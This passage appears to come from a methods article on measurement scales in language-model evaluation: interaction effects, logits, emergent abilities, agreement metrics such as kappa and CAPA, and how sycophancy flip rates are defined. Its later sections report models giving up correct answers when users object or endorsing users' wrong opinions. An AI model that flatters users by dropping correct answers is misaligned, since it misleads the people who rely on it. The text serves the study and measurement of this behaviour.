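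No lines cross here, because the larger model always does better and more pressure always does more damage. Suppose there were a scale on which each score was the sum of one number for the model and one for the level of pressure. The large model under mild pressure beats the medium model under none, so large + mild > medium + none. The medium model under strong pressure beats the small model under mild pressure, so medium + strong > small + mild. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives large + strong > small + none. But the large model scores 50% under strong pressure and the small one 55% under none, so the assumed scale can't exist and the models do respond differently. This check is called double cancellation. With real data, the last comparison needs enough questions to rule out noise as the cause of the 5-point gap.

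Removable interactions also occur in experiments with people. People tend to judge a statement as truer if they have seen it before, and this effect is usually largest for statements they are unsure about. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalyzed two experiments and compared four explanations. Repetition might raise the latent plausibility of all statements equally, or it might have a larger effect on plausible statements, implausible ones, or those in between. With equal prior probabilities for the four explanations, the first had a posterior probability of 98.2% in one experiment and 99.6% in the other. The larger effect on uncertain statements was therefore compatible with a constant effect on latent plausibility.

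All four explanations used the probit curve, however, so the comparison did not test whether that curve was right. As Aktepe and Heck point out, converting the same probabilities to logits produces another pattern, with larger effects for very plausible and very implausible statements. For example, a rise of 0.4 on the probit scale from 0.60 to 1.00 is 11.6 percentage points, or 0.70 logits. The same rise from 1.74 to 2.14 is 2.5 percentage points but 0.95 logits. Using logits instead of percentages removes the crudest effect of a ceiling, but researchers still have to choose between curves that differ most near 0 and 100%.

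### False interactions from the wrong statistical model

Researchers often test for interactions with regression, which involves choosing a scale, even if they don't think about it. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, write the expected outcome as *f*(b₀ + b₁x + b₂z + b₃xz), where b₃ is the interaction between *x* and *z*. For language models, *x* could be whether pressure is present and *z* the size of the model. Linear regression assumes that *f* is a straight line. If the outcome is a right or wrong answer and the true *f* is a logistic curve, linear regression can show an interaction even when b₃ is zero.

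In the worked example, the models at 50% and 90% lose the same 1 logit, but a linear regression gives an interaction of 9.9 points. According to Domingue and colleagues, the problem is worst for outcomes with rates far from 50%, which include most behavior scores of strong models.

In one published study of whether trauma strengthens the link between a person's genes and depression, the result depended on the choice of regression. A linear regression found a significant interaction, with a much steeper genetic effect among people exposed to trauma. A logistic regression on the same data found no significant interaction, and the lines for people with and without trauma exposure were parallel.

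Logistic regression can also produce false interactions if it ignores guessing. In the four-option example, every model lost 1 logit of knowledge. An ordinary logistic regression on the accuracy figures would estimate losses of 0.99 logits for the model at 99%, 0.94 at 90%, 0.55 at 50% and 0.15 at 30%. A researcher would wrongly conclude that susceptibility increases with ability, which is the reverse of what the percentages suggest for most of these models. A regression with a floor at 25% recovers the equal losses, provided that models guess at random when they don't know the answer.

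Changing the scale doesn't always change the conclusion. Šimkovic and Träuble (2021), in *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, describe an earlier check of 47 experiments on how long babies look at things. With raw times, 15 experiments showed a significant difference. After a log transform, 5 more became significant and 1 was no longer significant, so the result changed in 6 of the 47. In their own experiment, Šimkovic and Träuble found that models on different scales mostly led to similar conclusions, except about the effect of age on how quickly babies lose interest. This is only mildly reassuring for research on language models. The 47 tests compared two averages, which is less sensitive to scale than testing for an interaction, and looking times have no ceiling close to the typical value.

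### The differential-deficit problem

Clinical psychologists faced a version of this problem when they tried to identify which mental processes are specifically impaired in schizophrenia. *Windows to the soul* (Yoon, Sheremata and colleagues, 2013) explains that patients do worse than healthy people on almost any test, so a low score on one test is weak evidence of a problem with a particular mental process. In 1973, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman argued that giving two tests and looking for the larger deficit can also mislead, because some tests separate any two groups better than others do.

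Suppose patients are 1 logit behind healthy people in both memory and attention. On a memory test of medium difficulty, healthy people score 62% and patients 38%. On an easy attention test, the scores are 97% and 92%. The gap is 24 points for memory and 5 for attention, so the patients seem to have a special problem with memory. If the memory test had been easy and the attention test of medium difficulty, they would have seemed to have a special problem with attention. The same ambiguity arises when a paper finds a small language model far behind a large one in resisting pressure but only slightly behind in some other behavior.

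The Chapmans' remedy was to match the tests before comparing the groups, by choosing items so that healthy people show the same average, spread and reliability on both tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than random error. Multiplying it by the observed variance gives the true-score variance, which the Chapmans used to measure how well a test separates people (its discriminating power). Vytal, Cornwell and colleagues (2013), in *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition*, calculated this measure when they compared verbal and spatial memory tasks under threat of electric shock. Without it, a larger effect on one task might only have meant that the task was more sensitive.

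*Confidence in visual detection, familiarity and recollection judgments is preserved in schizophrenia* (2023) compares patients with healthy people on tasks of similar difficulty. The patients did worse at detecting faint images, recognizing familiar items and recollecting details, with estimated deficits of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.62. The data favored equal deficits over unequal ones by a factor of 2.6 to 3.7. This modest evidence suggests that an apparent deficit specific to one ability can be absent when the tasks are comparable.

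Critics question how well matching works. Kang and MacDonald simulated many pairs of tests in 2010 and found that true-score variance was a poor guide to how well a test separated two groups. Matching can also change what a test measures. If a researcher makes an easy attention test harder by lengthening the instructions, the test also measures memory. Two tests that match for healthy people may not match for patients, whose scores fall in a different part of the scale.

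Another approach is to find a task where the suspected abnormality should help. A patch of gray stripes normally looks fainter when high-contrast stripes surround it. Yoon and colleagues report that this effect is reliably abnormal in patients. If the effect is weaker in patients, they should judge the patch more accurately than healthy people do, and Dakin and colleagues observed this in a 2005 experiment. A general deficit would have made the patients less accurate. This argument is as strong as one from a crossing interaction, because it depends on which group scores higher and not on the size of the gap. The counterpart for language models would be a large model that outscores a small one without pressure but scores lower than the small one under pressure.

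Correlations can have the same problem. Cooper, Gonthier and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition*, compared 89 patients with 117 healthy people on an attention test and a memory test. Accuracy on the two tests correlated more strongly among the patients in all 12 comparisons, and 4 of the differences were significant. In one comparison, the correlation was 0.39 for patients and 0.07 for healthy people. Many healthy people do almost perfectly on parts of the attention test, which leaves little variation to correlate with their memory scores.

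Lower reliability explains only a small part of that gap. For this comparison, Cooper and colleagues calculated that measurement error would allow a correlation of at most 0.82 in patients and 0.74 in healthy people. The narrower range of ability among healthy people may explain more, or the link may really be stronger in patients. A weak correlation between accuracy and sycophancy among five models that all score above 95% is just as hard to interpret.

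### Sudden jumps in ability

The best-known argument about scales in AI research was about emergent abilities, which Jason Wei and colleagues defined in 2022 as abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, tests on small models would give little warning.

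Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metric could create such jumps. They considered a model that writes an answer of *L* tokens, the pieces of text that language models produce one at a time. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*^*L*. For a ten-token answer, raising *p* from 50% to 80% increases the share of fully correct answers from 0.1% to 11%, and raising *p* further to 99% increases it to 90%. Steady improvement in *p* therefore produces a score that stays near zero for a long stretch and then climbs steeply.

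Schaeffer and colleagues used arithmetic problems and models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to test whether sudden jumps in performance between smaller and larger models depend on the metric. When they counted how many tokens separated an answer from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size. With larger test sets, they also found that small models were sometimes right on tasks where their accuracy had seemed to be zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

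Under their assumptions, the score for complete answers is a monotone transformation of the score for single tokens, so the sharpness of the rise is removable in Loftus's sense. This does not make accuracy per token the true scale, and Wei objected that people often want a fully correct answer. Someone who asks for a sum has little use for an answer with most of the digits right. If a task is useful or dangerous only when a model completes every step, the jump in completed tasks is real for the people it affects.

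Later work also found flat stretches that did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On several benchmarks, performance stayed at chance level until prediction error fell below a threshold, even under metrics that gave gradual credit. A monotone transformation can't remove a stretch where scores are truly equal, although showing exact equality is as hard here as it is for borderline interactions. Also in 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues traced part of the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the wrong options. Accuracy depends on how much probability a model gives to each wrong option, which is harder to predict from scale than the probability of the right answer. The 2023 argument therefore explains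 many of the early jumps but does not show that every ability improves smoothly.

### Latent susceptibility or harm to users

Loftus held that a percentage of correct answers is interesting only for what it reveals about a theoretical quantity, such as memory strength. A reviewer of the later paper by Wagenmakers and colleagues objected that it is useful to know that, over a week, older people forget more of what they learned. Wagenmakers and colleagues agreed, and said that the problem arises only when researchers extend the finding to the underlying process.

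Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, make the same distinction with a memory experiment in which recall falls by 16 points after thorough study and by 30 points after brief study. Recall rates did fall faster after brief study, but whether memory strength also fell faster depends on the scale used for it, and they see no good grounds for assuming that recall measures more than the order of memory strengths. Repeating the experiment would not settle this, because a result can replicate every time and still depend on the scale.

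For a company that deploys a language model, raw percentages are usually the right choice. Over 100,000 conversations, the pressure from the worked example would add about 23,100 wrong answers for the 50% model and about 1,700 for the 99% model. The accuracy of these counts depends on how closely the test questions match what users ask. The ratio of error rates with and without pressure may also matter. Pressure multiplies the 99% model's error rate by 2.7 and the 50% model's by less than 1.5, so a company that tested only without pressure would underestimate the stronger model's errors by a larger factor.

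A claim that larger models have a weaker tendency to please is about a latent quantity, so logits are a reasonable starting point. But Wagenmakers and colleagues warn that a logit transform can make the lines parallel without being more meaningful than other scales, and that a single proper scale may not exist. They suggest trying several plausible transformations and checking whether the pattern holds for high, medium and low scores. They also recommend matching the groups at the start, for instance by giving each person enough study time to recall half of a list. If two models start from the same accuracy, they start at the same point on every scale, so the one that scores lower under pressure has fallen further on all of them.

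Even then, models with equal average scores can differ in their chances of answering individual questions correctly. Suppose pressure lowers the logit by 1 on every question. A model with a 50% chance on each question falls from 50% to 26.9%. A second model also averages 50%, but has a 99% chance on half of the questions and a 1% chance on the rest. Its score falls only to 48.8%, a loss of 0.05 logits if a researcher converts the two averages. The second model looks about twenty times less susceptible, although pressure had the same effect on every question. To detect this, researchers need to estimate the chance of a correct answer on individual questions before converting to logits, using repeated draws or a statistical model such as item response theory.

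## When is a consistent model only an accurate one?

Models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. If the two models with 50% accuracy in the previous example each take the test twice, the one with an even chance on every question gets the same result, right or wrong, on about half of the questions, while the other does so on 98%. High accuracy leaves much less room for such differences, because two runs that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the questions.

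### The attainable range of agreement

Suppose two sets of answers to the same questions have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂. The sets might come from two runs of one model, two wordings of the questions or two different models. The same limits apply to answers given with and without written reasoning, and before and after a user's objection.

Agreement, the share of identical answers, is lowest when the mistakes fall on different questions. The first set is then wrong on a share 1 − *a*₁ of the questions and the second on a separate share 1 − *a*₂, so both are right on the remaining *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1. If that number is negative, the lowest agreement is zero, provided each question has at least two wrong options. Agreement is highest when the mistakes overlap as much as possible and the wrong answers match. The less accurate set still misses some questions that the other gets right, so agreement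 can't exceed 1 − |*a*₁ − *a*₂|.

If errors are independent, both answers are right with probability *a*₁*a*₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). With *K* options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, two wrong answers match one time in *K* − 1. The expected agreement is therefore

*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*K* − 1)

The table gives the results for four options.

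| Accuracies | Lowest agreement | With independent errors | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 25% | 0% | 25.0% | 100% |
| 60% and 60% | 20% | 41.3% | 100% |
| 95% and 95% | 90% | 90.3% | 100% |
| 25% and 60% | 0% | 25.0% | 65% |
| 25% and 95% | 20% | 25.0% | 30% |
| 60% and 95% | 55% | 57.7% | 65% |

A model with 95% accuracy on two versions of a test will give the same answer to at least 90% of the questions, however erratic its mistakes are, whereas a model with 60% accuracy on both reaches 90% agreement only if it repeats at least three quarters of its mistakes exactly. A difference in accuracy between the versions also limits how high agreement can be. If rewording the questions lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 60%, agreement must be between 55% and 65%, so a low consistency score adds little to what the drop in accuracy already shows.

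The values in the middle column depend on how errors spread across the wrong options. If all errors on a given question fall on the same wrong option, two runs at 60% accuracy agree on 52% of questions by chance instead of 41.3%.

### Error consistency and CAPA

Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, is the usual remedy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for pairs of people who sort items into categories. He calculated the agreement expected by chance from how often each person used each category.

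*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applies kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong, and calls the result error consistency. If two runs have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, the agreement expected by chance is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). Two runs with 95% accuracy and independent errors therefore get a kappa of 0, although their raw agreement is above 90%.

Error consistency doesn't account for which wrong answer a model gave. Suppose two models are right on the same 25 of 100 questions and choose different wrong options on the other 75. Their error consistency is 1, even though they gave the same answer on only 25 questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to correct this. CAPA uses the same kappa formula, but its expected agreement includes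 the division by *K* − 1, so the two models get a CAPA of 0.

CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for the same option and adds up the products. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions. The expected agreement is calculated with the mean probability each model gives to the right option instead of its accuracy. If the probabilities are unavailable, researchers can set the chosen option's probability to 1 and the rest to 0.

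The same answers can get very different agreement scores depending on the formula. In *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) give an example of two sets of answers to six questions. Both sets are right on the same five questions and give different wrong answers to the sixth. The paper calculates a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 and a CAPA of 0.45. Error consistency for the same answers is 1.

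CAPA also depends on confidence because it uses probabilities. In another example by Mishra and colleagues, two sets of answers have the same top choice on all three questions, each with a probability of 0.50. Because they rank the remaining options differently, CAPA is −0.13. Even an exact copy of the first set would score 0.13 against it, because spreading probability over several options lowers the products of the probabilities. A less confident model can therefore get a lower CAPA than a more confident one when neither changes its answers.

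### Kappa still depends on accuracy

Kappa subtracts the agreement that accuracy would produce by chance, but accuracy still limits the values it can take. If two sets of answers are 95% and 60% accurate, their error consistency can't exceed 0.15. Even at 95% and 90%, the maximum is 0.64. Geirhos and colleagues say that kappa "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it."

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and neural networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and counted the shape as the right answer. Error consistency averaged 0.33 between people and was 0.71 between two networks, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S. Between people and ResNet-50 it was only 0.07, which they took as evidence of very different strategies. But people averaged about 78% accuracy and ResNet-50 had 18%, and at those accuracies error consistency can't exceed about 0.12,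 so the observed value is more than half of the maximum. The strategies may well differ, since the networks mostly classified the images by texture, but the gap in accuracy already shows that.

Kappa can still provide information that accuracy doesn't. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 vision models with people at recognizing objects from silhouettes. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, only four matched the error consistency that people had with each other. In 37% of pairs of models, the more accurate model had the lower error consistency. Accuracy does limit kappa, however, so Athreya and Malladi's argument that it leaves kappa free to vary is only partly true. When a model with 95% accuracy is compared with people who are right 75% of the time, kappa can't exceed 0.27, so a very accurate model may score low because it avoids mistakes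 that people make.

Equal accuracies remove this limit but not the whole problem. Suppose a model knows some of the answers to a four-option test, gives those every time and guesses evenly on the rest. Two runs then agree on everything it knows and on a quarter of its guesses, which makes raw agreement equal to its accuracy *a*. Putting this into the CAPA formula and simplifying gives

CAPA = (4*a* − 1)/(4*a* + 2)

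The result is 0 at 25% accuracy, 0.25 at 50%, 0.32 at 60% and 0.48 at 95%. The model follows the same rule throughout, but its chance-corrected consistency rises because it has learned more of the answers. The correction assumes that correctness in one run is independent of correctness in the other, but a model that has learned an answer usually gives it in both runs.

When Mishra and colleagues asked eight models the same questions in 20 languages, larger and more accurate models had a higher average CAPA across languages. This might mean that large models treat languages more alike, but models that know the same facts in every language and guess the rest would show a similar trend. Small models may also have larger gaps in accuracy between languages, which would lower their maximum possible CAPA.

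Goel and colleagues report a related trend across 130 models, which they sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher among the more capable models, and they conclude that models' mistakes are becoming more alike. Models in the same group have similar accuracy, so unequal accuracy is unlikely to explain the trend. Guessing by weak models could explain some of it, but probably not all, because similarity was slightly higher on harder questions, where more guessing should have lowered it.

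### At 99% accuracy, one question can decide the score

Suppose two runs of a model on 200 questions each have 99% accuracy, so each contains two mistakes. The runs get the same result on 98% of the questions if they share neither mistake, 99% if they share one, and 100% if they share both. The figure expected by chance is 98.02%, so error consistency is about −0.01, 0.50 or 1, and each additional shared mistake raises it by about half the distance between chance and perfect consistency.

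When two runs both have accuracy *a* and a share *s* of each run's mistakes recurs in the other, their error consistency (kappa) equals 1 − (1 − *s*)/*a*. Near the ceiling, *a* is close to 1, so kappa is almost exactly *s*. Strong models make few mistakes, which makes *s* hard to estimate precisely. If one of two mistakes recurs, the exact 95% interval for *s* runs from about 1% to 99%. Narrowing the margin of error to 10 points either way would take about 96 mistakes, or 9,600 questions at 99% accuracy.

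A shared mistake gives a researcher reason to doubt that a model's errors are independent. If they were, two runs with two mistakes each would share at least one only 2% of the time. But the researcher can't tell from this whether the model repeats a tenth of its mistakes or nearly all of them.

### Position bias and other floor effects

Weak models can look consistent because of biases unrelated to the questions. The most familiar is position bias, a preference for an answer in a particular place. Suppose a model answers four-option questions at random, choosing "A" 70% of the time and each of the other letters 10% of the time. Two runs with the options in the same order will agree on 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of the questions, about twice the 25% expected from uniform guessing.

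The way researchers summarize repeated answers can raise the floor further. Many papers report modal agreement, the share of answers that match the most common one. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) proves that this measure is biased upward in small samples, because chance helps decide which answer becomes the most common. With four answers per question, a model that guesses evenly among four options has an average modal agreement of 53%. The share of answer pairs that match averages 25%, which is the correct figure.

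A permutation test measures the floor instead of assuming one. The researcher keeps both sets of answers but pairs each answer in one set with an answer to a different question in the other, so the remaining agreement can't depend on the individual question. For the model that prefers "A", this floor is 52%, so its corrected agreement is 0. The table compares the three corrections, assuming that the correct options are spread evenly over the letters and stay in the same order. CAPA uses only the chosen answers.

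| Two runs of a model | Raw agreement | Error consistency | CAPA | Permutation-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accuracy, independent errors | 90.3% | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Knows a third, guesses the rest | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Guesses, with "A" 70% of the time | 52% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 1 | 1 | undefined |

CAPA and error consistency count a preference for one letter as real consistency, and the permutation test counts accuracy as consistency. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can address both problems by shuffling the options between runs and comparing the text of the chosen options rather than their letters. The model that always answers "A" then agrees with itself only 25% of the time, and its CAPA falls to 0.

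Shuffling doesn't work for behavior without answer options. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) studied whether AI agents take the same steps when they get a task in another language. Agents could choose among five tools, such as search, translation and a calculator. The researchers scored the similarity of the agents' sequences of tool calls, with 1 meaning identical. Because agents also vary between runs in one language, they divided the similarity across languages by the similarity within a language, and called the ratio retention. With greedy decoding, four large models had a retention of 71–73%.

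They then measured the floor by comparing sequences from different tasks, keeping the language and approximate length the same. Average similarity was still 0.561, because short sequences from a set of five tools often look alike. Across the four large models, similarity was about 0.606 between languages and 0.837 within one. Without subtracting the floor, retention is 0.606/0.837, or 72%. Subtracting the floor from both values gives (0.606 − 0.561)/(0.837 − 0.561), or 16%. Calculated separately for each model, the corrected retention was 15–18%.

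The correction also reversed the order of two small models. Qwen3-8B had higher retention than Gemma-3-4B before the correction (0.735 against 0.654) but lower retention after it (0.109 against 0.155). Qwen3-8B used about two tool calls per task, and on one benchmark its sequences for different tasks had a similarity of 0.947, compared with 0.950 for the same task in two languages. So little range was left that an error of 0.005 in the floor would have turned a small positive result into a negative one.

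However, this floor may be too strict. If every task in a benchmark requires translating a passage and then answering, an agent is right to repeat those steps, but the permutation test treats the repetition as chance. The corrected 15–18% measures how much of the task-specific behavior carries over to another language. The uncorrected figure may be more useful to a company that wants to know whether costs and steps will stay the same.

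Missing answers can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Two empty sequences are identical, so they get a similarity of 1. GPT-OSS-120B produced no readable sequence in 76.4% of its runs and still had the two highest uncorrected scores in the study. Its runs were unreadable mainly because it named tools in ordinary prose, which the researchers' software could not read. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore excluded pairs with an empty sequence and reported the failure rate separately.

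Fixed chance baselines are simpler but less reliable. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to write something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether their own text had that property. They assumed a chance level of 1/2 for ten yes-or-no tests and of 1/4 and 1/5 for two multiple-choice tests, and rescaled the scores with the kappa formula. In all ten yes-or-no tests, "yes" is the consistent answer, so a model that approves everything would get a perfect 1, and correcting for a baseline of 1/2 would not lower that score.

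Some of the corrected scores were below zero. When models had to write a right answer with incomplete reasoning, they later recognized it as incomplete only 46% of the time, for a corrected score of −0.08. Mistral Large confirmed only 28% of its own invalid examples, for a score of −0.44. If zero were a true floor, scores would rarely fall that far below it, so the model must have been leaning toward "no" or failing to write what the prompt asked for. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they did not separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. Showing each model texts that lack the property would have measured that tendency. If a model says yes to 90% of the texts that have the property and 80% of those that lack it, the fixed baseline gives a score of 0.8, but the measured one gives (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

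### Models that are consistently wrong

If consistency were only a by-product of accuracy, models would rarely repeat a particular wrong answer. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested this with GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and made three variants of each kind. They then scored how well the answers agreed on a scale from 0 to 1.

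Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency of 0.8 or more. In 77.7% of those cases, or nearly half of all errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to all the variants. The model's overall accuracy of 91% can't explain this much repetition. If its errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, it would give a particular wrong answer to all three variants about once in 40,000 attempts.

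Consistency helps identify errors, even though 60% of them were in the high-consistency group. That group contained about 90% of all answers, so it would have contained about 90% of the errors if consistency were unrelated to accuracy. The error rate was 5.8% in that group and 33.7% among the less consistent answers. Keeping only the consistent answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but most of the errors would remain.

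The percentages are less certain than they would be if all 23,170 observations were independent. Zhang and colleagues produced these observations by combining 800 questions with different changes and test setups, so one persistent mistake can count many times. They also found 159 cases where both models were consistently wrong, compared with 45 shared errors expected by chance. Some of this excess may occur only because certain questions are hard for every model.

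How strongly agreement indicates a right answer depends on how a model's wrong answers are distributed. Khanbayov and Kurban show that if wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, none can account for more than a third of all answers, so an answer the model gives more often than that must be right. If all the errors fall on one option, that option can be the most common answer at any level of agreement above one half. On charts that three vision models mostly misread, the errors were typically concentrated enough that agreement would have had to exceed 67–75% to guarantee a right answer, and about half of those charts would have required even more.

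More consistent models can even make more of some kinds of mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency scores with how often the models repeated medical errors that clinicians had confirmed. After adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions, they found that more consistent models repeated more of these errors (p = 0.036). Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict errors on that concept, so the finding rests on differences between at most ten models. A tendency to approve any text could also have raised some models' consistency scores.

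Khanbayov and Kurban also tested the effect of rewarding consistency directly in training. They drew each chart in several styles and trained a model to give its own most common answer across the versions. Accuracy fell in all five training runs. They attribute the drop to systematic misreadings, since a model that usually misreads a chart in the same way will learn to misread it that way every time.

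## What does a sycophancy flip rate measure in weak and strong models?

A model that never changes an answer has a flip rate of 0%, so it looks immune to sycophancy even though it ignores every user who points out a real mistake. Whether a change of answer is good or bad depends on which answer was right. The first large study of sycophancy, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), did not measure this. It put an invented biography of the user before a question about politics or philosophy and measured how often the model agreed with the user's views. The questions had no right answer, so the score could not reflect accuracy.

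A year later, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked five models factual questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They could then count how many right answers a model lost, but this score depended on how many right answers the model had given at first. In their review of earlier methods, Huang and Zhang note that the test had no version without the objection, so it could not measure how many answers would have changed anyway.

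### Definitions that rank models differently

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists accuracy, agreement with false suggestions and flip rate as ways to measure the behavior. In practice, researchers use at least four scores:

- The fall in accuracy is baseline accuracy minus accuracy under pressure, in percentage points.
- The right-to-wrong flip rate is the share of initially right answers that the model abandons. Many papers call these flips regressive.
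- The two-way flip rate also counts changes from wrong to right, which many papers call progressive, and divides by all answers.
- The follow rate is the share of final answers that match what the user asserted, right or wrong.

Suppose a user contradicts every answer, suggesting a wrong option when the model is right and the right option when the model is wrong. A weak model with 40% accuracy gives up half of its right answers and accepts 30% of the corrections. A strong model with 95% accuracy gives up a quarter of its right answers and accepts 80% of the corrections.

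| Score | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy, counting only challenges to right answers | 20 points | 23.8 points |
| Fall in accuracy, counting all challenges | 2 points | 19.8 points |
| Right-to-wrong flip rate | 50% | 25% |
| Two-way flip rate | 38% | 27.8% |
| Follow rate on equal numbers of right and wrong answers | 40% | 52.5% |

The strong model looks more sycophantic in three rows and the weak model in two. The weak model looks better on the fall in accuracy because it has only 40 points to lose and because corrections make up for most of its losses. The follow rate in the last row gives equal weight to the strong model's few mistakes and its many right answers. Gupta and colleagues, for example, used a set balanced in this way, testing one model on 60 questions it had answered correctly and 60 it had not. They recommend reporting the two directions separately,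 because the pooled rate can change when only the set of questions changes.

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, shows a reversal of this kind. It challenged three models on their answers to algebra and medical questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest overall sycophancy rate, at 62.5%, compared with 57.4% for Claude Sonnet and 56.7% for GPT-4o. But 53.2 points of Gemini's rate were changes from wrong answers to right ones. Its right-to-wrong rate was the lowest, at 9.3%, compared with 18.3% for Claude Sonnet and 14.4% for GPT-4o. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that SycEval's overall rate does not distinguish justified corrections from giving in to pressure. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses only SycEval's right-to-wrong flips, on the grounds that wrong-to-right flips are "not clearly an error."

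Fanous and colleagues divided right-to-wrong flips by all responses instead of by the initially right ones, so even their right-to-wrong figures depend on initial accuracy. If two models each abandon 30% of their right answers, one with 90% accuracy would score 27% and one with 40% accuracy would score 12%, making the weaker model look better. The mix of subjects also affects the figures. Across the three models, 48% of the flips on medical questions went from right to wrong, compared with 10% on algebra. Medical questions made up 45% of GPT-4o's flips but only 23% of Gemini's, which may explain part of Gemini's low figure. On algebra alone, the right-to-wrong share of flips was slightly higher for Gemini than for GPT-4o.

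Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the cases more fully. They gave 14 models about 42,000 short factual questions, first alone and then with a user's opinion that was either right or wrong. They worded the opinions in 21 ways. Combining the model's first answer with the user's opinion gives four rates, shown here as averages over models and topics.

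| Answer without an opinion | User's opinion | Change counted | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right to wrong | 19.5% |
| Right | Right | Right to wrong | 4.5% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong to right | 52.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong to right | 9.6% |

The second and fourth rows show that some answers change for reasons other than deference. In the second, the model dropped a right answer that the user had endorsed, and in the fourth, it switched to the right answer even though the user had suggested a wrong one.

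### Answers that change without pressure

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts. A researcher asks once, happens to get a right answer and adds the question to the "initially correct" set. If the model then answers afresh, it will be wrong 40% of the time, even if nobody objects. Because the researcher selected the question for its right first answer, accuracy on the second attempt regresses to the model's usual 60%.

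For a whole test, the expected loss is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of p, where p is the chance of a right answer on each question. This loss is much larger for weak models. In the earlier four-option example, the model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest would lose 37.5% of its initially right answers if it answered every question again, while the model that knows 96% would lose 0.8%. Their right-to-wrong flip rates would therefore differ by almost 37 points even with no user pressure. Sampling several answers per question helps identify which right answers were lucky guesses.

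Fresh attempts are an imperfect baseline because the model's first answer stays in the context during a conversation, and models tend to stick to what they have already written. Researchers therefore need a matched control that replays the same conversation without the user's objection. The effect of the objection is the flip rate with it minus the flip rate without it.

Huang and Zhang measured how far the two baselines differ. They took moral questions on which a model usually gave one verdict but occasionally the other, and replaced its answer in the conversation with the less common verdict. They then asked for a final answer without objecting to the inserted one. If the conversation had had no effect, the models would have returned to their usual verdict 79% of the time. The actual rate was about 42% when the inserted answer was a bare verdict and 31% when it included a rationale of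 normal length. An evaluation without a control would have counted all of these returns as sycophancy.

A control can also reveal effects of the added text itself. *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy* (andrejfsantos, 2025) reports a small experiment in which a user's wrong opinion lowered Mistral 7B Instruct's accuracy on science questions from 75% to 40.7%. An unfinished sentence that named no answer lowered it by only about 1 point. Mentioning a wrong option in an unrelated story, such as one about a shop called "Answer A," lowered accuracy by 12 points more than the same story with a neutral name. After subtracting both effects, andrejfsantos attributed about 22 of the 34 points to sycophancy. This assumes that the effects add up in percentage points, but subtracting them in logits gives almost the same share, a little over 60%.

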